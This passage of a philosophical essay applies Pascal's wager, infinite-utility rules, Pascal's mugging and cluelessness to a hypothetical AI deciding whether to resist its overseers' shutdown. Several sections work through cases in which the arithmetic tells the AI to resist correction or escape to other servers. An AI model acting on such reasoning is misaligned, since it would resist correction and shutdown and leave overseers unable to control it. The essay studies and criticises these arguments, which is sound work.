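- Accept: 0.000002 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 + 0.999997 × 0.5 = 0.5000005

The options tie again. The 1,000 units of harm don't change the scores, because every finite result has the value 0.5. But Bartha treats a top score as necessary, not sufficient, for being the best option, so the harm could still decide between them in a further comparison.

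An AI that cared more about avoiding the infinite loss would put ordinary results higher on the scale. If it took the gamble only when the gain had more than a two-thirds chance, ordinary results would sit at two-thirds, and accepting correction would come out slightly ahead. The tie therefore depends on the AI caring equally about the infinite gain and the infinite loss, and nobody has yet given it a reason to.

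### Hyperreal and surreal utilities

Another approach replaces ∞ with hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers that obey the normal rules of arithmetic. They also include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Half of a positive infinite hyperreal is smaller than the whole, and any hyperreal minus itself is zero. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Howard Sobel's view that, for decision theory, this option "works and is done".

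Bostrom is less satisfied, because someone still has to decide which number a given future is worth. One method uses running totals and gives sensible answers in the following examples. A future with one unit of value every day has the running totals 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., and this endless sequence stands for an infinite number, ω. A future with two units a day has the totals 2, 4, 6, 8, ..., which stand for 2ω. A future with one unit a day and a single bonus of two units is worth ω + 2.

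But a future's days might be worth +1, −2 and +1, repeating forever, which gives running totals of 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and so on. An empty future's total is always 0, so the first future is ahead of it infinitely often, behind it infinitely often and level with it infinitely often. To settle such cases, mathematicians choose an ultrafilter, a rule for which infinite sets of days count as "almost all" days. Some ultrafilters make the first future better than the empty one, some make it worse, and others make the two equal. Whether the good and bad days cancel therefore depends on a mathematical choice unrelated to the days themselves.

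Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway devised in the 1970s. Conway builds each new number from two sets of earlier numbers, so that it lies above everything in the first set and below everything in the second. For the infinite number ω, the first set contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the second is empty. The numbers ω − 1, ω/2 and 2ω are all distinct, and ω − ω is 0, so equal and opposite infinities cancel.

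Surreal numbers also deal with the continuity axiom, which ordinary infinite values violate. If heaven is worth ω dollars, a 1/ω chance of it is worth exactly one dollar. Chen and Rubio prove that a surreal utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy suitably adapted versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

If every infinite gain in the laboratory is worth ω and every infinite loss −ω, the calculation is short:

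- Resist: 0.000003ω − 0.000002ω − 999.995 = 0.000001ω − 999.995
- Accept: 0.000002ω − 0.000001ω = 0.000001ω

Accepting correction is better by 999.995 units, which is the 1,000 units of harm times the chance that resisting has a finite result. The AI needs no separate tie-breaker, because adding a finite amount to a surreal infinity produces a different value.

Chen and Rubio apply the same arithmetic to three gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everybody, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. With credences of 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is best, at 0.3ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal's wager makes mathematical sense but doesn't remove the need to weigh evidence, since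 the best choice depends on how likely each god is.

The best choice also depends on the sizes of the infinities. If Apollo's reward is a higher order of infinity than anything Zeus offers, atheism wins even with the original credences, which make Zeus five times as probable as Apollo. In the laboratory case, such a difference could favour either side. If the suffering under r− is worth −ω², which is infinitely worse than −ω, the AI should accept correction even if r− is a billion times less likely than r+. If the gain under r+ is worth ω² and nothing else is, the AI should resist, however small its credence in that gain, as long as it isn't infinitesimal.

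Hájek objects that no surreal number can represent Pascal's salvation, which nothing could improve on, because adding 1 to any surreal number, even ω, makes it larger. Chen and Rubio point to Frederik Herzberg's 2011 hyperreal model, in which a finite bonus adds nothing to heaven but a lower chance of heaven is still worse. Hájek's objection matters little for an AI, which need not regard endless happy lives as the best thing possible. A harder question is where the sizes of infinite outcomes should come from. Chen and Rubio's theorem derives utilities from preferences between gambles, so an AI has definite sizes to calculate with only if it already has very detailed preferences about infinite outcomes.

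Critics of the wager can also use an infinitesimal credence to cancel an infinite gain. If the AI's credence in r+ were 1/ω instead of 3 in a million, a gain of ω would add only 1 unit to the value of resisting, far less than the harm. Hájek credits the idea to Graham Oppy, and notes that someone might arrive at such a credence by spreading their belief evenly over infinitely many rival gods. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, however, leaves the product of an infinite utility and an infinitesimal credence undefined, because there is no good way to choose which finite number it should be.

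### Limiting ratios

Jackson and Rogers offer a method that uses only finite numbers. They assume that a finite being cannot enjoy infinite value in a single moment, so an infinite reward must be a finite amount received in each period, forever. They then calculate the expected values over longer and longer lengths of time and find the limit that the ratio between them approaches.

In their example, a man called Peter is choosing among eight worldviews. Each promises its followers 10 units of pleasure a year, but they differ in how much pain they threaten for everyone else and in how long the pleasure and pain last:

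| Worldview | Credence | Pain per year for others | Duration | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 10 | 100 years | 2 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | 0 | For ever | 2 |
| Plato's | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 years | 2 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 2 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | For ever | 4 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | For ever | 4 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 20 | For ever | 5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 20 | For ever | 3 |

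After one year, atheism has the highest expected value because Peter gives it half his credence. After 10,000 years, Plato's worldview and Buddhism tie for the highest, and after 100 trillion years Buddhism alone has the highest. Beyond that point, the finite rewards and punishments become negligible, and the expected values approach the ratio 2:2:2:2:4:4:5:3. Peter should choose Islam because it threatens outsiders with twice as much pain as Mormonism or Hinduism does, and because he finds it three times as likely as Christianity, which threatens the same amount.

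The ranking of the options is more meaningful than the ratios between their values. Universalism holds that everyone goes to heaven, so it adds 2 units a year to all eight options. Without it, every option would have a negative value, from −0.5 units a year for Islam to −1.4 for the four options in last place. Islam would still come first, but calling it two and a half times as good as atheism would no longer make sense.

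Suppose that, in the laboratory, each infinite gain adds one unit of value a day forever and each infinite loss removes one. After a trillion days, resisting has an expected value of about 999,000 units and accepting has one of 1,000,000. After a quadrillion days, the figures are about 999,999,000 and 1,000,000,000. The ratio approaches 1:1, so the options tie in the limit. Jackson and Rogers let finite consequences count when the infinite ones balance, so the AI should accept.

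Some futures have no limiting ratio. If an afterlife repeats a pattern of pleasure and pain, Jackson and Rogers take the average, but their method cannot handle an afterlife in which pleasure and pain follow no pattern. Growth is also a problem, because if the number of happy lives under r+ doubles every century while the numbers under the other three hypotheses stay constant, r+ eventually outweighs them all, even if the AI considers it the least likely.

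### Which rules agree

The extended decision rule, relative utilities, surreal utilities and limiting ratios all find a tie between the laboratory AI's infinite prospects if its infinite gains and losses are the same size. To see what happens when they are not, call the size of each gain G and the size of each loss L. In millionths, resisting is worth 3G − 2L and accepting is worth 2G − L, so resisting is better by G − L. Put another way, an AI that switches from accepting to resisting takes on one extra chance in a million of infinite gain and one extra chance in a million of infinite loss. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which is larger:

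| Rule | Equal sizes | Losses twice as large | Gains twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended real numbers | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Schlesinger's rule | Resist | Resist | Resist |
| Extended decision rule | Tie, so accept on finite grounds | Tie, so accept on finite grounds | Tie, so accept on finite grounds |
| Relative utilities | Tie | Accept | Resist |
| Surreal utilities | Infinite parts tie, so accept on finite grounds | Accept | Resist |
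| Limiting ratios | Tie, so accept on finite grounds | Accept | Resist |

The extended decision rule uses only probabilities, so it gives the same answer in every column. An AI that has no idea how to compare endless happiness with endless suffering might reasonably prefer the rule for that reason. But if the AI has any view on how they compare, even the common one that extreme suffering is worse than extreme happiness is good, the rule doesn't use that information. To argue that the stakes cancel, overseers therefore have to defend an assumption about the sizes of the infinite gains and losses as well as one about their probabilities.

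### Infinitely many hypotheses

The AI could keep dividing its four hypotheses without end, according to which server it escapes to or how many lives its discovery supports. It can give every hypothesis on an endless list a positive credence, as long as the credences shrink fast enough. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* discusses gods who each reward people for stepping on a particular number of pavement cracks. If the god of n cracks gets a credence of 1/2ⁿ, every god has a positive credence and the total does not exceed 1.

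The sum of infinitely many terms, though, can depend on the order in which they are added. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek's Pasadena game (2004) is an example. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, you win 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and lose the same amount if n is even. So you win $2 if the first heads comes on toss 1, lose $2 if it comes on toss 2, win about $2.67 on toss 3 and lose $4 on toss 4. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on.

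If you add the terms of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … in that order, the total approaches 0.69. If you instead add one positive term, then four negative ones, then the next positive term and the next four negative ones, and so on, every term still appears exactly once, but the total approaches 0. With five negative terms after each positive one, it approaches −0.11. A theorem of Bernhard Riemann's, which *On infinite ethics* cites, shows that for any total you choose, some order of the terms will produce it.

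Suppose the AI has an endless list of hypotheses about what resisting would lead to, with the same credences and values as in the game. Each stake is finite, but the order in which the AI adds them determines whether they support resisting, support accepting correction or cancel exactly. Unlike coin tosses, hypotheses about servers and discoveries have no natural order. Sorting them into gains and losses doesn't help, because the positive terms add up to ∞ and the negative terms to −∞, so the total is again ∞ − ∞.

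A single future can have the same defect, because its total can depend on the order in which people are counted. *On infinite ethics* describes a world with infinitely many people at a welfare level of +2 and infinitely many at −1. If you count them alternately, the total rises without limit. If you count three people at −1 after each person at +2, it falls without limit. If you count two people at −1 after each person at +2, it keeps moving between 0 and 2.

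The extended decision rule avoids the Pasadena problem only because it ignores sizes within an order of infinity. It adds up only credences, which can't total more than 1, and a sum of positive numbers with a finite total is the same in any order. If a rule multiplies credences by sizes, and the sizes can grow without limit, the sum can depend on the order. Bartha's test for the best option applies only to problems with finitely many acts and states. Chen and Rubio also restrict their theory to finitely many states, because the mathematics of infinite surreal sums is still being developed.

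Jackson and Rogers reply that people face infinitely many possibilities in every decision, and manage by ignoring some and grouping the rest. This is a fair defence of everyday reasoning, where sensible groupings usually lead to the same choice. In the Pasadena case, however, the choice depends on the grouping. An AI that groups each gain with the next loss finds a net reason to resist correction, while one that groups each gain with the next five losses finds a net reason to accept it. The claim that the considerations cancel has no definite meaning until something determines which grouping to use.

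## Whether cancellation has to be exact

Suppose the AI settles on a short, fixed list of hypotheses, so that the order of addition no longer matters. Its overseers can then give a common reply to infinite wagers, which is that for every story in which escaping leads to endless happiness, there is an equally likely one in which it leads to endless misery. The two cancel, leaving only the 1,000 units of ordinary harm, so the AI should allow the shutdown.

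Bostrom examines this reply as a defence of the extended decision rule, which puts infinite value first. Defenders of the rule want to show that it won't tell anyone to do anything monstrous. They argue that we have no information favouring one infinite scenario over its opposite, so finite considerations decide after all, and feeding the starving still beats genocide. Bostrom's answer has four steps:

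1. Infinite considerations have lexical priority, so any imbalance among them outweighs every finite consideration.
2. Credences in infinite scenarios respond to many loosely related things, including how simple a hypothesis seems, analogies with other experience, what various authorities have said, and hunches.
3. It would be "almost miraculous" if these influences always balanced perfectly.
4. There will therefore be a remainder, and the remainder decides.

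Bostrom writes about human moral decisions, but the same steps apply to the laboratory. The first step holds under both the extended decision rule and surreal utilities. Bostrom doesn't recommend acting on the remainder, and he counts it against a theory if it implies that we should.

The second step is plausible for an AI that learns from text and experiments. Its credence r+ might rise slightly when it reads an optimistic paper about baby universes, and r− might rise when its overseers find another bug. A novel about a persecuted scientist could also shift r+ slightly, if the AI takes the analogy seriously. Its closest equivalent to a hunch may be a leaning left over from training.

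For the third step, Bostrom says the balance would have to be accurate to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond. Suppose r+ and r− could each be any multiple of 10⁻¹⁹ up to one in a million, which allows ten trillion values. If all are equally likely and nothing links the two credences, the chance that they match is one in ten trillion. The AI would need a similar match in every decision it faced. The tie in the laboratory example (3 − 2 against 2 − 1) depends on round numbers that real credences would be unlikely to have.

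The weak point is the assumption that nothing links the credences. Heads and tails have the same probability because the coin is symmetrical, not by coincidence. The credences on both sides of the AI's choice could also match exactly if a single reason fixed them both. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* asks what evidence could support such a "perfect symmetry" between belief and unbelief, and finds it highly unlikely that both have exactly the same chance of leading to heaven.

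Bostrom adds that the appeal to cancellation can backfire. Someone who gives up everything for heaven at least acts on a firm belief. But if the weightier considerations have cancelled, the decision may depend on "the merest hunch", and it is even harder to accept that a hunch justifies any finite sacrifice. For example, an AI that found its four hypotheses almost perfectly balanced might wreck a city because the novel about the scientist tipped the balance.

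### How close is close enough

With finite stakes, the two sides don't have to balance exactly. Let H be the size of every gain and loss in the four hypotheses, and let C be the expected ordinary cost of resisting. Resisting is then worth (r+ − r−) × H − C, and accepting is worth (a+ − a−) × H. Resisting is better by

(r+ − r− − a+ + a−) × H − C

Call the part in brackets D. It is the overall credence advantage of resisting, and resisting wins when D × H is greater than C, or in other words when

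D > C/H

Duncan derives a matching inequality for Pascal's wager. Christianity has a higher expected value than unbelief when p_c − p_s > f_a/H. Here p_c and p_s are the probabilities of a god who favours Christians and a god who favours sceptics, H is the value of salvation, and f_a is the net worldly advantage of unbelief. A god who saves only Muslims doesn't affect the left-hand side, because that god would save neither the Christian nor the unbeliever. Duncan's H is arbitrarily large, so f_a/H is practically zero and Christianity has the higher expected value whenever p_c is greater than p_s.

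Suppose the AI's D is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, and C is 10¹⁰. If one unit is the value of a human life, C is more than the value of everyone on Earth. With an H of 10³⁰, the credence advantage is worth 10⁻¹² × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁸ units. That is a hundred million times the cost, so the AI should resist. Other values of H give different answers:

| H | Threshold, C/H | D × H | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
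| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10³ | Accept |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁸ | Accept |
| 10²² | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁰ | Tie |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | Resist |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 10⁸⁸ | Resist |
| Infinite | 0 | Infinite | Resist |

The stakes therefore determine how exact the cancellation has to be. If H is 10¹⁵, the overseers only need to show that the credences balance to within one in a hundred thousand, but if H is infinite, they need to show that the credences balance exactly. The paperclip maximizer in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* gave in to a threat to which it gave a probability of 10⁻¹², but it had no rival hypothesis. With rival hypotheses of the same size, the difference between the two sides' probabilities would have to be 10⁻¹² to have the same effect.

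The threshold also matters less if D shrinks as H grows. Suppose the AI finds bigger promises harder to believe, so that D halves whenever H doubles. D × H then stays the same, so if it starts below C, it remains there. Duncan discusses a similar case, an arbitrarily small probability of an arbitrarily large reward, and prefers to call the expected value indeterminate. A shrinking D doesn't help with a strictly infinite gain, where any ordinary positive D is enough.

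The laboratory AI's original credences, in millionths, were r+ = 3, r− = 2, a+ = 2 and a− = 1, so D was zero. If r+ rises to 3.000001, an increase of one part in three million, D becomes 10⁻¹². With infinite gains and losses of equal size, the rules that found a tie now give these results:

- **Extended decision rule:** resisting scores 1.000001 in a million, against 1 in a million for accepting.
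- **Surreal utilities:** resisting is ahead by 10⁻¹²ω minus about 1,000 units, which is still infinite.
- **Relative utilities:** resisting scores 0.5000005000005, against 0.5000005.
- **Limiting ratios:** at one unit a day, the extra credence takes a quadrillion days, or 2.7 trillion years, to make up for the 1,000 units of harm. After that, resisting stays ahead for ever.

All four rules now favour resisting, even if the harm were 10¹⁰⁰ units. The original wager breaks the continuity axiom with a similar jump, which Hájek and Jackson place where the chance of salvation reaches zero. With infinite stakes on both sides, the jump comes at D = 0 and is twice as drastic. As D rises past zero, the AI should switch from accepting correction to resisting it, however large the finite harm from either choice.

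### An AI that does the arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) worried that an AI would notice a difference of one in a trillion, which people normally don't. He imagined an AI that uses some limited version of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method for setting priors. It expresses each hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs more credence. Each extra bit of length roughly halves the credence.

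But a short program can describe an enormous number. In Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless someone hands over five dollars. The story deserves a tiny prior probability, but not one nearly small enough to offset the number of people. Yudkowsky suggests a probability written as a decimal point, then enough zeros to fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

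Yudkowsky thinks the original wager is easy to answer by arguing that the infinities cancel, because there are so many possible gods and infinities seem "featureless and blank". But an AI that insisted on working out the probabilities would not assume that they cancel. If they did not cancel exactly, the "tiny differentials" between them would outweigh everything else in its decision.

One commenter under the post objected that refusing to pay seems as likely to save the people as to kill them. The commenter compared it to typing QWERTYUIOP, which might cause a near-infinity of deaths if we live in a badly programmed simulation, but might just as well save lives. Another commenter answered that the stranger had made a threat, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A further reply expressed doubt that this applies to someone who claims not to be an ordinary person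 and opens with an outrageous story. These commenters are disagreeing about the sign of D, and even a weak argument would be enough for an AI that calculated D.

Most people would laugh at the stranger and keep the five dollars. In effect, they round both chances to "practically nothing" and treat them as equal. This rounding makes unequal credences exactly equal. If the laboratory AI rounded to nine decimal places, an r+ of 0.000003000001 would become 0.000003000, D would return to zero, and the AI would accept the shutdown.

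Rounding a credence to nine places changes it by at most half a billionth, which makes no practical difference in everyday decisions where 1,000 units are at stake. When H is 10³⁰, the same error can change expected value by 5 × 10²⁰ units, far more than the loss of 10¹⁰ units. The AI therefore can't defend rounding by claiming that its effect on expected value is negligible. Two almost identical credences can also fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the AI will then treat them as a billionth apart.

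Yudkowsky argues that people dismiss such things without being told to, whereas a chip does not check whether its code is reasonable. An AI trained on human writing may well pick up this habit, so the worry applies most directly to a system designed to calculate.

Such a system could only approximate Solomonoff priors, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every string of data (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). The priors also depend on the choice of programming language. Suppose the hypotheses behind r+ and a+ each take a program of 20 bits, which gives each a credence of about one in a million. In a different language, the second program might take 21 bits, and that change alone would halve a+ and lead the AI to resist its overseers. Resisting would have an advantage of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than 400,000 times the D that broke the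 tie above.

More evidence may not settle whether D is positive or negative. Exact Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge as data come in, but Neth shows that computable approximations may not. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable pattern. Two approximations can give probability zero to different patterns, so their probabilities may differ forever, even on the same evidence. Two laboratory AIs could therefore share all their data, calculate carefully and still disagree about the sign of D.

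D may be undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives positive credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, with those credences staying above a computable lower bound. It proves that if the sizes of the agent's utilities also grow without limit in a computable way, the expected utility of every choice is undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) reaches a similar result for an AI choosing between whole policies, and suggests that a bounded utility function is perhaps the simplest remedy. A tiny D can therefore decide what an AI does only if something keeps its expected utilities defined. A limit on utility would do that, but if the limit is 10³⁰, a D of 10⁻¹² can still outweigh everyone on Earth.

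### Unequal gains and losses

A remainder can also come from a difference in the sizes of the stakes. Suppose resisting might bring a gain of G or a loss of L, the AI gives each possibility a credence of p, and nothing else is at stake. The net value is p × (G − L), which is zero only if G and L are equal. If the loss is twice the gain, the net value is −pG, the same as if the AI faced only a possible loss of G. For the stakes to cancel, the gain would then have to be exactly twice as likely as the loss.

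Even a tiny difference between G and L is enough to stop them from cancelling. Let p be one in a million and L be 10³⁰, and suppose G is larger than L by one part in a trillion. Resisting is then worth 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹² × 10³⁰ = 10¹² units, a hundred times the 10¹⁰ units lost by resisting. It is hard to imagine how anyone could compare vast happiness with vast suffering that precisely.

With infinite stakes, such differences count only under decision rules that are sensitive to them, such as those using surreal utilities. Bostrom concedes in a note that it is unclear how to make the extended decision rule sensitive to different sizes within the same infinite order, and says a supporter might hope that this limitation makes no practical difference. That hope seems optimistic, since Bostrom also shows how little it takes to tip the balance.

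Differences in the order of infinity have a larger effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that a rival god must offer an infinite reward to threaten the wager, since an infinite reward outweighs any finite one. This seems to rule out Kali and Odin. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* extends the idea to infinities of different sizes, holding that larger ones dominate smaller ones. It adds that supernatural hypotheses may be more likely to involve the larger infinities than scientific hypotheses, such as universes made in a laboratory.

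If that is right, the AI might have considered the wrong hypotheses. All four concern physics and software, and a faint credence in a god who gives a higher order of reward to obedient machines, or to rebellious ones, would override them. There is also no highest order, because mathematicians can always construct a larger infinity. Bostrom's procedure for different orders starts with the greatest, so an AI with some credence in rewards of every order would have no starting point.

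### When a misprint changes the answer

In the earlier case, r+ is 3.000001 in a million, H is 10³⁰ and D is 10⁻¹², so resisting is ahead by about 10¹⁸ units. Suppose the AI then notices a misprint in its research notes and lowers r+ by a millionth of its value, to about 2.999998 in a million. A person wouldn't notice so small a change in their own beliefs, but D is now about −2 × 10⁻¹², and accepting is ahead by about 2 × 10¹⁸ units. An hour later, the AI realises that the misprint didn't affect its results, so it restores r+ to its old value and should once again resist.

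Such reversals are not always a fault. If you have to choose between two identical doors, one of which leads to a disaster, the faintest clue should decide which you open, and a stronger clue pointing the other way should change your mind. This seems sensible because you lose nothing by following a clue. The AI, however, would sacrifice 10¹⁰ units because of its clue. Much of what seems wrong with the reversals is therefore the rule's disregard for finite losses, which would be just as troubling if D never changed sign.

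Even if differences this small are mostly noise, as critics might object, a large enough H can still favour resisting. Suppose the AI estimates that it judges the sign of D correctly only 50.0001 per cent of the time. Its expected D falls from 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. With an H of 10³⁰, resisting is still worth 2 × 10¹² units, or 200 times its cost. If H is infinite, unreliability removes the reason to resist only if the AI is exactly as accurate as a coin toss, and that exact balance would also have to be justified.

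Bostrom counts the dependence on tenuous speculation as a fault separate from fanaticism, and asks whether the wrongness of genocide could "dangle on such a dainty thread". This is a better objection than the one about reversals, because it also applies when the rule gives the right answer. At noon, the AI accepts correction because of a misprint. The AI's defect and its overseers' right to repair it have no influence on the decision.

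Even so, rejecting the rule has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or intransitivity. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any sure gain for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. On a timid theory, it can be acceptable to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On an intransitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The AI's rule is reckless, and anyone who replaces it with a theory that isn't must accept timidity or intransitivity.

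The instability, then, is mostly a discomfort for the rule as a theory, but it is a much more serious objection to building an AI that follows the rule. If the AI accepts correction because D is −2 × 10⁻¹², its overseers have almost no assurance about what it will do an hour later. Anyone who can show it a well-chosen sentence can change its decision, including the philosopher in Yudkowsky's post who tries the mugging on an AI as a joke.

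The AI might try to wait for better evidence. Bostrom notes that, under the extended decision rule, even a slight improvement in our understanding of infinite scenarios would be enormously valuable, so research into them could become a top priority. The AI would then have a strong reason to put off anything irreversible. But its overseers plan to shut it down this evening, and delaying them to keep thinking would already be resisting correction.

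## When opposite hypotheses deserve equal credence

An AI that can't find a difference between two credences hasn't shown that they are equal. If kitchen scales read 200 grams for each of two apples, one apple may still be a tenth of a gram heavier. When the stakes are infinite, the AI needs a positive reason to think the credences are exactly equal.

People can have such a reason even when they know very little. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn and is about to toss it. Each coin in the urn has a black side and a grey side, and every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey. You don't know how biased the drawn coin is, or which way, but your credence that it will land grey should be exactly one half, because everything you know about the urn applies equally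 to both sides.

The AI could justify exact cancellation in the same way only if everything it knows applied equally to resisting and to accepting correction. Philosophers have discussed such symmetries in cases about coins, charities and God, so the laboratory cases below extend their work.

### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, you should give rival hypotheses equal credence when you have no more reason to believe one than another. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves illustrates this with a coin you know nothing about except that someone is about to toss it. Any credence in heads other than one half seems arbitrary.

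Giving each possibility equal credence leads to different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. Red gets a credence of one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into red and nine other colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Pascal's suggestion that God's existence is like a coin toss. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but you shouldn't give each result a credence of one half.

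The laboratory AI faces the same problem. Suppose r+ and a+ add up to 3 in a million, r− and a− are equal, and the AI uses indifference to divide the 3 millionths. D, the overall credence advantage of resisting, then depends on how it lists the possibilities (all figures are in millionths):

| Possible sources of infinite gain | r+ | a+ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting; accepting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
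| Escaping to one server; escaping to another; accepting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Resisting; accepting a pause; accepting retraining; accepting shutdown | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.5 |

Infinite stakes cancel only under the first list. The second gives the AI an overwhelming reason to resist correction, and the third an overwhelming reason to accept it.

Because of such cases, many philosophers reject the principle altogether. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because the paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers, for example, often start from a "flat" prior that favours no answer, and anyone who refused to do so would have no grounds for trusting a test result. Nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but people can still recognise some cases where indifference is clearly correct.

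### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves gives helping an old lady across the road as a clear case. Your help delays her, you and everyone you pass. Some of those people will conceive different children as a result, and a descendant of one of those children might become a murderous dictator.

The actual effects of helping almost certainly don't cancel out. If you take 10,000 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, you end up on average about 80 steps from where you started, and that average grows with the square root of the number of steps. But the expected effects do cancel, because every story in which helping produces the dictator has an exact counterpart in which not helping does. Greaves argues that you should give the two stories equal credence, and calls this situation simple cluelessness.

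The counterpart swaps the acts and leaves the outcome alone. This makes it a better model for the overseers than their usual reply, which pairs endless happiness with endless misery. If G and L are again the sizes of each infinite gain and loss, resisting is better than accepting, before ordinary costs, by

(r+ − a+) × G − (r− − a−) × L

If hypotheses that differ only by swapping the acts deserve equal credence, then r+ equals a+ and r− equals a−, so both brackets are zero whatever G and L are. If the swap is instead between happiness and misery, then r+ equals r− and a+ equals a−, which leaves (r+ − a+) × (G − L). This is zero only if the gain G equals the loss L or r+ equals a+. Overseers who can show that the acts are interchangeable therefore don't have to compare endless happiness with endless suffering.

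Some stories about the laboratory do have exact counterparts. The escape might change when a stranger gets home, and so which child the stranger conceives, and that child's descendants might build a happy civilization that lasts forever. The shutdown could change when the stranger gets home in just the same way.

Greaves defines complex cluelessness by three conditions: you have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be much better than those of another, you have some reason to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons. The main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, and Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require equal credence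 in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

To find out which kind of cluelessness the AI faces, we can try swapping the parts of its four hypotheses:

| Pair | What the swap would require | Cluelessness |
|---|---|---|
| r+ and a+ | An AI that is switched off finishes its research | Complex |
| r− and a− | An AI that is switched off builds a computer full of suffering minds | Complex |
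| r+ and r− | The AI escapes to create happy lives and creates endless misery by the same steps | Complex |
| a+ and a− | A sound successor makes the discovery and fills the new space with misery | Complex |
| The stranger's journey and its counterpart | The shutdown, instead of the escape, changes the timing | Simple |

The first two swaps produce nonsense, because an AI can do things while it is running that it can't do when it is off. The next two produce possible stories, but the AI has reasons to think them more or less likely than the originals. A system that aims to produce happy lives is presumably more likely to produce them than misery, unless its fault has affected its aims.

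Each of the AI's credences probably rests on some stories of both kinds. In the earlier case, D is one in a trillion. Suppose coincidences such as the stranger's journey contribute half a millionth to each credence. Removing them lowers all four credences equally, so D stays the same. Indifference removes the coincidences but leaves the remainder that comes from reasons.

Even the coincidences may not be symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. In the laboratory case, an escape might frighten the technicians, and frightened people might put off having children. That gives the AI a slight reason to expect a different population if it escapes, so the case is no longer purely one of coincidence. If that tendency has any effect on D, the AI can't ignore it when the stakes are infinite, however weak it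 is.

### Is the mirror image equally simple?

Solomonoff priors give two hypotheses the same prior credence if their programs have the same length, which provides a precise test for symmetry. Replacing "gain" with "loss" seems like an easy way to turn a hypothesis into its opposite, and it shouldn't make the program any longer. The two priors would then be exactly equal, without needing a separate principle of indifference.

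But the length of an English sentence is a poor guide to the length of a program. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that Thor sounds like a much simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, although a program that simulated Thor's whole mind would be much longer. Likewise, a program for r+ has to describe a world, including whatever physical arrangement makes endlessly many minds happy, and it need not contain the label "gain". Nobody has shown that the shortest program for suffering minds is exactly as long, and one extra bit would halve its prior.

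The designer of a programming language could make the priors of r+ and a+ equal by reserving the first bit of every program for a switch. With the switch at 0, the program runs as written, and at 1, it runs with resisting and accepting swapped, so every program has a twin of the same length. However, another designer could write a language in which the swap takes ten extra bits, which would make the twin 1,024 times less credible. Choosing a language to get equal priors is much like choosing a list of possibilities to get equal credences. The switch also produces some twins that describe strange worlds, such as ones in which a machine works only when it is off.

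Simplicity can even favour one of two opposite hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by William Lycan and George Schlesinger that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than any of his rivals, because perfection is supposed to imply all his other traditional attributes, whereas a rival needs further details. If they are right, Pascal's God should get more credence than a god who rewards sceptics. An AI might similarly argue that r+ is simpler than a+, because r+ needs one capable system and a+ needs a team of people who diagnose a fault and build another system. It might also argue that a+ is simpler, because r+ needs a faulty AI to escape, survive and do sound research.

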